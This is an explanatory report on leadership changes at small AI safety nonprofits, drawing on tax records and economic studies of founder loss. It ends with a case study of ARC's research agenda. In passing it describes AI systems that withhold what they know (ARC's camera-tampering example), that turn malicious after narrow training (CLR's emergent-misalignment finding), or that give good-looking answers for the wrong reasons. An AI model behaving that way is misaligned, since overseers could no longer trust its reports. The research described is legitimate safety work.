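# Leadership changes and founder departures at small AI safety nonprofits

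## Small AI safety nonprofits and the people who run them

AI safety nonprofits are charities that try to reduce the risk of advanced AI systems causing large-scale harm. Some do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Others test AI models for dangerous abilities, work on regulation, or train new researchers. They get nearly all their money from grants and donations, often from a few funders. In 2025 the whole field, including university groups and some safety teams inside AI companies, employed very roughly 1,100 people across a little over a hundred organizations.

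Many of these nonprofits developed around one researcher, who chose the problems to work on, attracted the staff and gave funders a reason to trust the project. Since 2015, several of these researchers or their successors have left, changed roles or returned.

Most of the organizations have fewer than about 30 staff. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, lists five full-time researchers and one operations employee. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a British charity concerned with "s-risks", or futures with suffering on an enormous scale. CLR's *Team* page lists nine staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 and now works mainly on public communication and AI governance. Its annual tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), lists 28 employees for 2024. That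 includes everyone who drew a salary at any point in the year, so the number at work on a given day was probably lower.

### Who does what

A founder is a person who started the organization, whether or not they still run it. The chief executive manages it from day to day. A research lead sets the research agenda, which covers the problems the researchers work on and the methods they use. The board is a group of directors (trustees, in Britain) who are legally responsible for the organization. They appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. Funders hold no office, but how much of the work goes ahead depends on their grants.

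Job titles are a poor guide to who holds which role. The person who runs the organization is called the executive director at ARC, the managing director at CLR and the CEO at MIRI. MIRI reserves the word "director" for board members, so Nate Soares, who sat on the board, was its executive director, while his successor, Malo Bourgon, who is not on the board, is its CEO. The title "president" is even less reliable, since ARC's executive director is also its president, while MIRI's president helps set strategy but does not run the organization.

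In organizations this small, one person often fills several roles. Paul Christiano founded ARC, runs it, works as one of its five researchers and sits on its three-person board. MIRI divides the roles among more people. Bourgon runs the organization, and three of the five board members count as independent, which on a US tax return means roughly that the charity neither pays them nor does significant business with them. But co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was both board chair and head researcher in 2024, and MIRI paid him $599,970 that year, about two and a half times Bourgon's salary. MIRI said it made him chair in 2023 to reflect the great weight his views already carried in its strategy.

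The same people also hold positions at several organizations. Buck Shlegeris, one of the other two members of ARC's board, is chief executive of Redwood Research, a laboratory in Berkeley that does experimental alignment research. He once worked at MIRI, according to his staff biography, Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. Christiano used to advise METR and sit on its board, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. METR is a charity that tests AI models and began as a project inside ARC. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation introduced him as ARC's founder and a senior adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CLR's six trustees include two of its former leaders. A board member who understands the research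 well enough to judge a successor is therefore quite likely to be a former colleague or the head of a similar charity.

The role of funders is harder to see from outside, but an organization's accounts can show how much it depends on large ones. MIRI received $7.6 million in contributions in 2020, $25.8 million in 2021 and $1.6 million in 2022, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Contributions from many small donors would be unlikely to vary that much.

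### Key-person dependence

An organization has key-person dependence when its work, money or staff would be at risk if one particular person left. Nobody can observe this dependence directly while the person stays. A charity with a full board and tidy accounts may still depend heavily on one person, and a famous founder may turn out to be fairly easy to do without.

An organization can also depend on someone who doesn't legally control it. Christiano is one of three board members at ARC, and the other two could in principle outvote him, but they would then need to find someone else who could lead the research.

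The key person doesn't have to be a founder, either. Jesse Clifton didn't found CLR but led it for about five years. A reader who commented on the announcement of his departure (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, 2025) credited the research agenda Clifton had written alone with setting the stage for years of later work. If that is right, CLR had more to lose from his departure than many charities have from a founder's.

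### Three events that people confuse

"The founder left" is a loose phrase, and people use it for events that put different things at risk.

When a founder leaves the organization altogether, the staff lose both the author of the agenda and their daily supervisor, and the funders lose the person they know. Christiano, for example, left ARC in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the post.

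A founder may instead give up management but stay with the organization. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood Research, was its chief executive for two years and then became chair of its board, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. The organization then loses less knowledge than if the founder had left. Problems are more likely to concern authority, because the new chief executive answers to a board that includes the old one.

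A chief executive who inherited the job may also leave, as Clifton did at CLR in January 2025 and Luke Muehlhauser did at MIRI in 2015. How much this matters depends on whether the chief executive was the organization's key person. MIRI, for example, still had Yudkowsky when Muehlhauser left.

Some cases fall between these descriptions. At MIRI in 2023, Soares, who was not a founder, gave up management but stayed. Yudkowsky, a founder, was not chief executive before or after the change, and ended up in a higher formal position. The case is still closest to that of a founder who stays on, because the people who had shaped MIRI's direction all remained. Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, which runs fellowships and supports research on AI safety. In *New Executive Team and Board* (2024), she announced that she was leaving the director's job for a post at ARIA, a British government research agency,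 but would join PIBBSS's newly created board. She counts below as a founder who left, because she gave up both the management and the daily work.

Eight transitions at five organizations supply most of the evidence on what happens next.

| Date | Organization | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MIRI | Luke Muehlhauser hands over to Nate Soares | Later chief executive leaves |
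| February–June 2023 | MIRI | Soares hands over to Malo Bourgon and becomes president | Chief executive gives up management, stays; founder stays |
| By May 2024 | Redwood Research | Nate Thomas becomes board chair; Buck Shlegeris is chief executive | Founder gives up management, stays on the board |
| 2024 | ARC | Paul Christiano leaves for the US AI Safety Institute | Founder leaves |
| July 2024 | PIBBSS | Nora Ammann hands over to Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić | Founder leaves, joins the board |
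| January 2025 | CLR | Jesse Clifton hands over to Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor | Later chief executive leaves |
| August 2025 | CLR | Taylor leaves; Cook continues as managing director | One of two successors leaves |
| 2026 | ARC | Christiano comes back as executive director | Founder returns |

### Five measures, and where to read them

The same five measures apply to every case: survival, staff retention, research output, finances, and continuity of the research agenda.

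Survival means that the organization still exists and still does work. It is the easiest of the five to establish and probably the least informative, since a charity with money in the bank can exist for years without achieving much. Checking the organization's website is usually enough. In the United States, a charity that has dissolved must also declare it on Form 990, the yearly tax return that most charities must file and anyone may read.

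Staff retention can be checked by comparing lists of names from before and after the change. MIRI's return for 2024 names five paid officers and seven other well-paid employees. MIRI's *Team* page from spring 2026 still lists all five officers, but only two of the other seven. A name missing from a return proves little, however, because besides officers and a few other categories, charities must name only their five best-paid employees above $100,000. The researcher Peter Barnett is in MIRI's return for 2023, absent from the one for 2024, and on the team page in 2026. Team pages also go out of date. Redwood's biography of Thomas describes him as the current chief executive of Constellation, an AI safety research center, while *Nate Thomas*, on the staff directory The Org, lists him as a former one.

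Information about research output comes from publication lists and from annual reviews, in which charities tell donors what they did that year. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists CLR's papers, including its part in the first paper on "emergent misalignment", the finding that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior can turn malicious more generally. CLR also acknowledged that staff departures had significantly affected its community building. But CLR keeps much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks private, so a count of papers understates what its staff produced. Paper counts also lag behind the work, since a paper published six months after a leader leaves may consist mostly of work done before the departure.

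Reserves, measured in months or years of spending, are a better guide than annual income to whether an organization can get through a change of leader. MIRI took in $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, but it ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets, enough for about two years and four months at that rate of spending. CLR aims to hold 12 months of spending in reserve. Donors may restrict how some reserves are used, however, so a new leader with a new plan may not be able to spend them.

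Tax returns also arrive late and do not cover every group. MIRI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so on a similar timetable the first full-year accounts to cover Christiano's return to ARC would appear in late 2027. According to ProPublica, a US charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and one with revenue below $50,000 need only file an electronic notice. CLR is registered as a charity in England and Wales and reports to the regulator there instead. Fundraising appeals are more current, but charities write them to persuade. The public comments below them can help correct for this. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one reader asked why a rational funder should pick MIRI over other groups, and the employee who replied made clear that the answer was a personal opinion.

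Continuity of the agenda, meaning whether staff still work on the problems and use the methods that the departed leader chose, takes the most judgment to assess. Mission statements are nearly useless for this. In its tax return for 2024, MIRI still said its charitable purpose included building, if necessary, a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals, but the publications it listed on the same page were about regulation, the evaluation of AI models and the verification of international agreements. It is safer to check whether papers from before and after a transition address the same questions. A changed agenda is not necessarily a failure, since the new leader may have had good reason to drop the old one.

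Public records show who left more reliably than why. In its tax return for 2015, MIRI listed two executive directors, Muehlhauser with $27,083 in pay and Soares with $66,250. Muehlhauser's pay equals about five months at the previous year's rate, so the handover probably took place in late spring, but the figures don't explain why it happened. The records can also be wrong about dates. MIRI listed Soares as president in its returns for 2021 and 2022, although it later said he was executive director until 2023.

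CLR reported the month of Taylor's departure but not the reason. Taylor had planned from the start to spend four months exploring other options before making a longer commitment. This is consistent with an ordinary career decision but doesn't rule out other reasons. Only Clifton gave a public reason, writing that he had come to doubt whether anyone can tell if work against s-risks reduces suffering or adds to it. A reader thanked him for his candor.

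Leaders who explain why they left have reasons to be tactful. Many stay involved with the organization. Ammann joined PIBBSS's board, and Clifton and Taylor are trustees of CLR. A farewell post would be unlikely to mention it if a board had forced someone out or two colleagues had stopped speaking.

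## What an organization loses when its central researcher leaves

A research leader gives a small nonprofit at least four things that are hard to replace: unwritten knowledge of the research agenda, the ability to attract and train staff, the confidence of funders, and a reputation that makes people outside the organization listen to it. When the leader leaves, the organization loses some of this immediately and the rest over months or years, so it can look healthy for some time after a departure that has seriously weakened it.

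There are too few AI safety nonprofits to measure these losses statistically. Economists have measured similar losses among scientists, inventors and company founders, mostly by studying people who died unexpectedly. The timing of a sudden death is unrelated to how well the work was going, whereas people often resign because it is going badly. The results need some adjustment before they apply to a ten-person charity whose founder has left but can still be consulted.

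### Unwritten knowledge of the agenda

A written research agenda rarely records which approaches the leader tried and gave up on, why one problem matters more than another, or what result would be a reason to stop. Staff learn these things by asking the leader. For example, a researcher might get a puzzling result, and the leader might remember a similar one from two years ago and change the project's direction after a ten-minute conversation.

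When the central researcher leaves, staff can no longer talk through decisions with them, and projects in the middle of a difficult decision suffer first. Projects with a clear next step mostly carry on. The larger loss probably comes when these projects finish and the staff have to choose new ones, because that is when the staff most need the judgment that shaped the research agenda.

Research on scientists shows a similar delay. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors, all on the faculties of US medical schools, with similar researchers whose eminent coauthor had not died. The number of papers the coauthors published each year, with more weight for papers in frequently cited journals, fell by about 8% after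 the death, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline became statistically significant only after three to four years, and the coauthors never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take time to use up the star's last ideas, and that the absence may not hurt them until their next grant application.

The loss depended more on working on the same subject as the star than on working in the same place. Among the quarter of coauthors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's in subject, Azoulay and colleagues put the decline at 12.2%. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, although the institution may have compensated them in some way. At a nonprofit built on one person's agenda, nearly everyone works on the founder's subject, so the 12.2% figure is the more relevant one. It could still be too low, because the average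 coauthor in the sample had last published with the star nine years earlier, and many ran their own laboratories. However, close and recent coauthors lost only slightly more than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and followed 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of them. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors were earning 4% less than comparable inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. Those who had done the largest share of their patenting with the dead inventor lost the most. Averaged over the years after the death, the number of patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% if patents shared with the deceased are left out. Most of the loss therefore came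 from no longer inventing with that particular partner. Jaravel and colleagues also found that partnerships became more valuable with experience, so even a well-matched new colleague may not fully replace an old one.

The two studies probably describe different losses: a founder's ideas, which reach everyone who works on the agenda, and a working partnership between two or three people who have learned how to solve problems together. A small research nonprofit can lose both at once. Jaravel and colleagues found no harm to coworkers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor, but those coworkers were at firms with up to 2,000 employees. At a nonprofit with ten staff, everyone may have collaborated with the researcher who leaves.

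### Recruitment and mentoring

Good candidates often apply to an organization because they want to work with a particular person. That person can tell which candidates are promising, and trains the ones who join. After a few years, some trainees can supervise others, and the organization depends less on its founder.

A departure disrupts hiring and training at every stage. Junior staff lose their supervisor immediately, and someone who has just accepted a job may reconsider. Over the next year or two, applicants may get weaker, and the remaining staff may be worse at choosing among them. Staff who joined to work with the founder are likely to leave when a project or contract ends. By then the organization may have no one experienced enough to train their replacements.

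The best evidence on junior researchers comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect academics from German universities, which began in 1933. Between 13% and 18% of university researchers lost their posts within two years, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a review in Japanese (Onozuka [小野塚], 2012). Losses ranged from none in some departments to more than half the scholars in others. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this variation to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. Losing colleagues in their own department had no detectable effect on how much they published, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

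Coauthors and students fared worse. Waldinger (2009), an earlier version of the study, found a strong effect among coauthors. Jaravel and colleagues cite later estimates that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students but made no difference to professors. The paper's explanation is that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university. This fits rather well with the situation of a nonprofit that has one senior researcher and several people in their first research job. *Superstar Extinction* is less helpful here because it includes former trainees only if they had already become faculty members, and they did no worse than other coauthors.

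A department's output can also fall while everyone who remains works at the same rate as before. Waldinger's later study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compares the dismissals with the damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings and equipment, according to the research-data company Clarivate, and the damage lasted longer. Waldinger told Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run". This is consistent with the finding about colleagues, because a department's output includes the work of the people who left and stays low if nobody as good replaces them. For a nonprofit, failing to hire a comparable researcher could therefore be a bigger loss than any drop in the remaining staff's output, and comparing staff lists from before and after the departure would not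 reveal it.

### Funders' confidence

Few funders can check the details of technical alignment research, so they partly rely on their opinion of the person in charge. They may have known the founder for years and seen which of the founder's predictions came true. A successor has to build a track record from scratch.

An organization keeps the money it already has when its leader leaves, but talks about a new grant may stall, and a funder who has promised future payments may ask to see a new plan. The main test of funders' support comes at the next renewal, perhaps a year or two later. Reserves as large as MIRI's would further delay the effect of any lost funding, whatever donors thought of a new leader.

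Investors in startups face a similar choice between backing the person and backing the plan, which Medeiros Junior and Doornik (2021) describe as a central debate in entrepreneurial finance. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) summarizes a study of 156 fast-growing companies that eventually went public. Almost none changed their line of business after receiving venture capital, but their managers changed quite often. This suggests that a good plan can outlast the people who made it, although the study included only companies that had succeeded.

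Becker and Hvide point to a problem that arises before anyone leaves. If much of a firm's value lies in its founder, outside investors have less to rely on and may invest too little. Similarly, a charity's funder might like the founder but offer one year of support instead of three, for fear of what happens if the founder goes. The charity would then find it harder to hire the senior people who would make it less dependent on the founder.

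In *Superstar Extinction*, a star's influence over funding seems to have mattered little to coauthors. Those whose star had ties to the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, did not lose more than others, and neither did those whose star had been especially well funded. This offers little comfort to a 26-year-old researcher at a charity with three donors, who is in a weaker position than these coauthors. More than half of them had led a major NIH grant of their own, and the NIH is a large public agency with formal review panels.

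### Outside reputation and access

People at AI companies, government offices and other research groups answer a message because they know who sent it. These relationships can lead to early access to a model, an invitation to comment on a draft policy, or an introduction to a possible collaborator.

The organization immediately loses invitations that came to the researcher personally. A signed agreement, such as one giving researchers access to a company's models, lasts until it is due for renewal. The organization's name keeps some value for longer because people still read its old papers, but that value declines as the papers become outdated and the outsiders who remember them change jobs.

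The evidence on this channel is thin. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether coauthors suffered more when the star had linked scientists who would otherwise have had little connection with each other. They did lose somewhat more, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The data did not allow a test of influence over journal editors, which is closer to the kind of access a well-known founder provides. A famous researcher's presence may also discourage outsiders, since articles by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% after a star's death, according to Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

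### When a small company loses its founder

Studies of coauthors cannot show what happens to a whole organization. Becker and Hvide come closer with records of 16,127 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007, each with one person who initially owned more than half the shares. That person died by the end of 2010 in 205 of the companies. The researchers paired each of the 205 with a similar company started in the same year whose founder lived.

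Becker and Hvide found that founders' deaths lowered the survival rate of the companies they studied by about 16 percentage points and average sales by about 51%, counting closed companies as having no sales. Performance did not recover within five years, though they had expected it to. The damage was still large in companies with five to eight employees, which is about the size of many AI safety nonprofits. They found no effect in larger companies, perhaps because those varied so much. Nearly all the harm came from the deaths of founders who worked in the company, so losing an owner who only supplied money did much less damage.

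Any sudden change of leader is disruptive, and a founder's successor might be just as able but need time to settle in. To test whether this explained the harm, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founders who were chief executives with the deaths of hired chief executives. Losing a founder hurt companies more. The difference was large but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so this part of the argument is weaker than the rest.

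The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and reaches the same conclusion. Small startups suffered mainly by closing, while larger ones survived but grew less, with sales about 60% lower on average. The sample includes anyone who held at least 10% of a company at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Companies more than eight years old also suffered badly, whereas in the earlier, much smaller sample the effect was weaker for companies older than seven. An organization's age is therefore weak evidence that it no longer depends on its founder.

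Other people may matter as much as founders do. In the first Norwegian study, the deaths of employees who held a minority stake had no significant effect. But Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* that employees who joined a US startup in its first year were critical to its performance. Their comparison covers 25,000 startups that lost a founder or early employee to a premature death, according to NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*. Small startups ended up with fewer staff, less revenue and lower productivity. A nonprofit board that worries only about losing the founder could overlook a second researcher, or an operations manager who has been there from the beginning.

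A charity that loses its founder is less likely to close quickly than a small company is, so the Norwegian figures are a poor forecast for charities. A company's customers can stop buying within weeks, while a charity's grants usually run to their end dates. A dead owner's shares pass to heirs who may know nothing about the business, whereas a charity has no owner and its board can appoint a successor. The company data are also little help in predicting whether a charity will go on to do good research.

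### A founder who can still be phoned

A founder who resigns can give notice, write things down, introduce the successor to funders and answer questions afterwards. This should make the first few months considerably easier. It helps most with unwritten knowledge, as long as the staff know what to ask, and less with mentoring, which depends on someone noticing mistakes the junior researcher has missed. The founder's help also becomes less useful over time, because they stop following the work and have a new job to do.

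The German scientists show that an organization can lose a researcher's collaboration even when the researcher is still alive. Most of them emigrated soon after losing their posts, and Onozuka notes that their joint research with the colleagues who stayed almost ceased. Working together by letter between Germany and abroad in the 1930s was much harder than working by video call is now, and political danger discouraged contact, so for the colleagues who stayed, the break was much closer to a death than to an ordinary change of job.

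Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied US inventors whose teams risked breaking up because their employer had gone bankrupt. Inventors who depended heavily on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, although their old colleagues were presumably still reachable. Inventors who moved to a new employer together became more productive. Bankruptcy disrupts far more than a team, so these results exaggerate the effect of a single resignation. Still, the benefit seems to come from continuing to work together, and occasional phone calls may preserve only a little of it.

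A founder who leaves can also do damage that a founder's death would not. Baghai and colleagues found that former collaborators were likely to move together, and a founder who starts another organization may take the best staff along. Funders learn nothing about the agenda from a founder's death, but they may reasonably worry if the person who wrote it decides to work on something else.

Some founders, though, are no longer the best people to run what they started. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found evidence that replacing a founder improved the performance of startups funded by venture capital. Startups that replaced a founder did worse in a simple comparison, but struggling companies may be more likely to replace their founders. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees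 from joining rivals and so affect how many outside executives are available. The finding applies best to a nonprofit whose founder manages badly and whose research has other capable leaders. It applies less well to one whose founder is the only person who can direct the research, because making managers easier to hire would not solve that problem.

The studies suggest that a gradual decline in research and recruitment is more likely than a sudden collapse, at least where the founder leaves on good terms and the organization has money in reserve. The settings they cover differ too much from a ten-person charity to justify a percentage estimate.

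### Two leaders instead of one

Sharing the top job makes an organization less likely to lose all its leaders at once, but more likely to lose at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that each leader has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, independently of everyone else. A sole leader then has about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of staying for five years, and a 56% chance of leaving. With two co-leaders, the chance that at least one leaves within five years is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and the chance that both leave is about 31% (0.56²).

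Treating the two co-leaders' departures as independent is optimistic, since a funding crisis or a quarrel could drive out both at once. The last column of the table therefore includes a 5% chance each year of an event that makes both leave, while keeping each person's total risk of leaving at 15%.

| Within five years | One leader | Two co-leaders, independent | Two co-leaders, some shared risk |
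|---|---|---|---|
| At least one original leader leaves | 56% | 80% | 75% |
| Every original leader leaves | 56% | 31% | 37% |

Co-leadership makes a complete loss less likely but a partial loss more likely. An organization with two leaders can expect more frequent departures, and twice as many handovers on average if it always replaces those who leave. At CLR, one of the two new leaders left within the year.

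The 31% also includes cases in which the two departures are years apart. If the organization replaces anyone who leaves before the next year begins, and each newcomer has the same 15% annual risk, the chance of losing both leaders in the same year at least once in five years is only about 11%. Much of the protection therefore depends on finding and training another leader after the first departure, because until then the organization depends on a single person.

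This assumes that either leader could keep the organization going alone. Often co-leaders divide the work, with one directing the research and the other dealing with funders and staff. The organization then depends on both, and the relevant figure is the 80% chance of losing at least one of them. To get closer to the 31%, both need to understand the agenda, supervise researchers and know the main funders. That means duplicating some work, which is hard to do with only ten people.

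## The founder who left for government and returned: the Alignment Research Center

ARC is the only one of the five organizations whose founder left and later came back to run it. Paul Christiano worked mainly for the US government from spring 2024 until mid-2026, and Jacob Hilton, one of ARC's earliest researchers, led it in the meantime. ARC kept publishing while Christiano was away, and other people partly rewrote its agenda before he returned.

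### Founding and the METR spin-out

Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI. An early staff list in the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* names three researchers, Christiano, Hilton and Mark Xu, with Kyle Scott handling operations. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given ARC more than $260,000, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

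ARC's first technical report, from December 2021, was about "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI system guards a bank by predicting what the security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the system may correctly predict normal footage even though the system itself contains information that something is wrong. ARC wanted a way to make the system report such information.

In 2022, Beth Barnes left OpenAI and started a second project at ARC. Her team, ARC Evals, tested AI models for dangerous abilities, work that had little to do with ARC's mathematical research. An early page on METR's website described the project as "largely siloed", with Barnes in charge and Christiano as one of two named advisers. In December 2023, the team announced the end of its incubation at ARC and became a separate nonprofit, METR.

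The government announced Christiano's new job four months later. By then METR had its own leader, staff and legal identity, so his departure from ARC put only the theoretical research at risk. If the two had still been one organization, Hilton would have had to lead two groups doing quite different work. ARC would also have had to manage a conflict of interest, because Christiano's new job, like the work of Barnes's team, was to test advanced AI models.

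The spin-out also made ARC more vulnerable, because it no longer had a second program to continue if one ended. After December 2023, everything ARC did depended on a single theoretical agenda, which few people other than Christiano were in a position to direct.

### Christiano's two years in government

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which is housed at NIST, the standards agency. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks.

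The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis away from safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Christiano stayed through the change, and on his personal website he describes himself as a former technical lead of both the institute and its successor.

The date Hilton took over is less clear. He was writing ARC's public overview of its research by October 2024, and *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, listed him as ARC's executive director by December 2025. The date of Christiano's return is also approximate. ARC's team list did not yet show him in charge in mid-May 2026, but by July 22 Christiano's website listed him as executive director. Hilton stayed as vice president of research.

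It is also unclear how much time Christiano gave ARC in between. He does not seem to have held any formal position. A team list that ARC published while Hilton was president does not include him among the staff, the four outside research collaborators or the board. But he did contribute to the research. A post that was on ARC's blog by May 2026 covers joint work with Christiano and four people on that team list: Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Mike Winer and Victor Lecomte. ARC had therefore lost Christiano as a manager but could still work with him on at least some problems, a milder loss than most of the coauthors in the studies of scientists suffered.

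### Why the agenda was hard to hand over

ARC tries to predict how a neural network will behave by analyzing the calculations inside it. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and checking the outputs. Sampling is bad at detecting rare disasters, because a model that behaves catastrophically once in a trillion runs will probably look harmless in a million tests.

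Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, gives a simplified example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

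Real networks contain far more complicated structure than this, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. An explanation might be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible, so ARC wants an algorithm that can use the explanation to calculate the answer.

Since 2025, the agenda has centered on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output from *N* random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. The principle is, roughly, that for any kind of network there is a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure to exploit.

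ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic method must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the first hundred inputs all produce 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method with no explanation for the pattern would count only those hundred inputs, treat all the others as averaging 0, and arrive at 100 divided by the total number of possible inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the method must be given that explanation to use it.

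Neyman wrote that ARC's researchers have "strong enough opinions" about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. Winer, a physicist who collaborates with ARC, warns in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. Such unwritten knowledge makes a founder hard to replace, because a new leader could read everything ARC has published and still not know which solutions to accept. Hilton had worked with Christiano for years, so he was in a much better position than an outsider.

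### What ARC published under Hilton

ARC published several pieces of research in the first months after Christiano left. GreaterWrong's *Alignment Research Center* lists a September 2024 post by Xu on estimating rare failures in neural networks and an October post by Gabriel Wu on low-probability outputs of language models. Five days after Wu's post, Hilton published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) to show how ARC's recent work fitted together. Much of this research probably began while Christiano was still in charge, so it is weak evidence of how ARC did without him.

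The work from 2025 is more informative. Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022, a period that includes about two years under Christiano. He attributed most of this progress to the new goal of competing with sampling. Before that, ARC had wanted to produce mechanistic estimates but had no particular standard for judging whether they were good enough. Now its researchers could test whether a method was more accurate than sampling.

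By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that was competitive with sampling at estimating how much of a high-dimensional space lies on the chosen side of many randomly placed boundaries at once. The researchers had extended it to some related problems about random logic formulas and random matrices. They also had an algorithm for estimating the average output of simple neural networks with random weights. It did well against sampling in experiments, and they had sketched a proof that it worked. They had made partial progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer.

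Neyman's assessment needs some discounting because he was describing his own team's work in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs, and the results were not yet ready for publication. The results also mostly concern networks with random weights, whereas ARC worries about networks that have been extensively trained. By 2026, though, Winer was calling the algorithm for random networks one of the "crown jewels" of the approach. ARC had also started a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd for outsiders to improve on its algorithms.

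ARC's research direction changed less than the new vocabulary might suggest. ARC was already trying to explain network behavior mechanistically before Christiano left, and the algorithm for random networks uses a technique from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which ARC published in 2022. The technique starts with summary statistics of a network's inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn. In 2025, ARC changed its test of success and, with it, its choice of problems. It is unclear who first proposed the new goal, and Christiano may have had some part in it.

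The new goal also made part of the agenda easier to share with outside researchers. Winer considers the work on estimation "extremely parallelizable", since one academic could extend ARC's methods to the type of network used in language models while another tried a different kind of computation. Neither would need to know much about the rest of ARC's plan. The other parts are at a much earlier stage, according to his overview.

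| Part of ARC's plan | State of the work in 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behavior without relying on sampling | Most advanced; algorithms for random networks beat sampling |
| Detecting structure as training creates it, and using it to improve the estimates | Many half-formed ideas; no nontrivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | Little work so far, but ARC now has well-defined technical questions |
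| Deciding what behavior to train the model toward | The most neglected part of the agenda |
| Detecting when a model gives good-looking answers for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on hold; nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture |

Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how the optional last part would work. He writes that progress on the most neglected part requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment more broadly, and that few people have both. Christiano is one of those few, so this part of the agenda probably suffered most from his absence. It might have been neglected even if he had stayed, since Winer expects ARC will not be able to test ideas about it for years.

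David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, also raised doubts about the agenda. In 2025 he published a series of posts on obstacles to ARC's plans, including one about the optional part that is now mostly on hold. ARC drew attention to the series on its own blog. An organization that relied on its founder's authority to defend the agenda might have been less willing to do that.

### Who stayed and who left

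ARC kept a small core of researchers through the change. The team list from Hilton's time has five full-time researchers: Hilton, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson and Wilson Wu. Scott was still there, with two colleagues in operations. Xu, one of the three researchers on the early list, had become an outside collaborator, alongside Winer, Andrea Lincoln and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

The list from after Christiano's return also has five full-time researchers, but he is one of them, so at least one of the earlier five is no longer on it. Operations staff fell from three to one. One of the three, Kris Chari, is now listed among METR's operations staff. The lists do not give reasons for these changes, and some may be unrelated to who was in charge.

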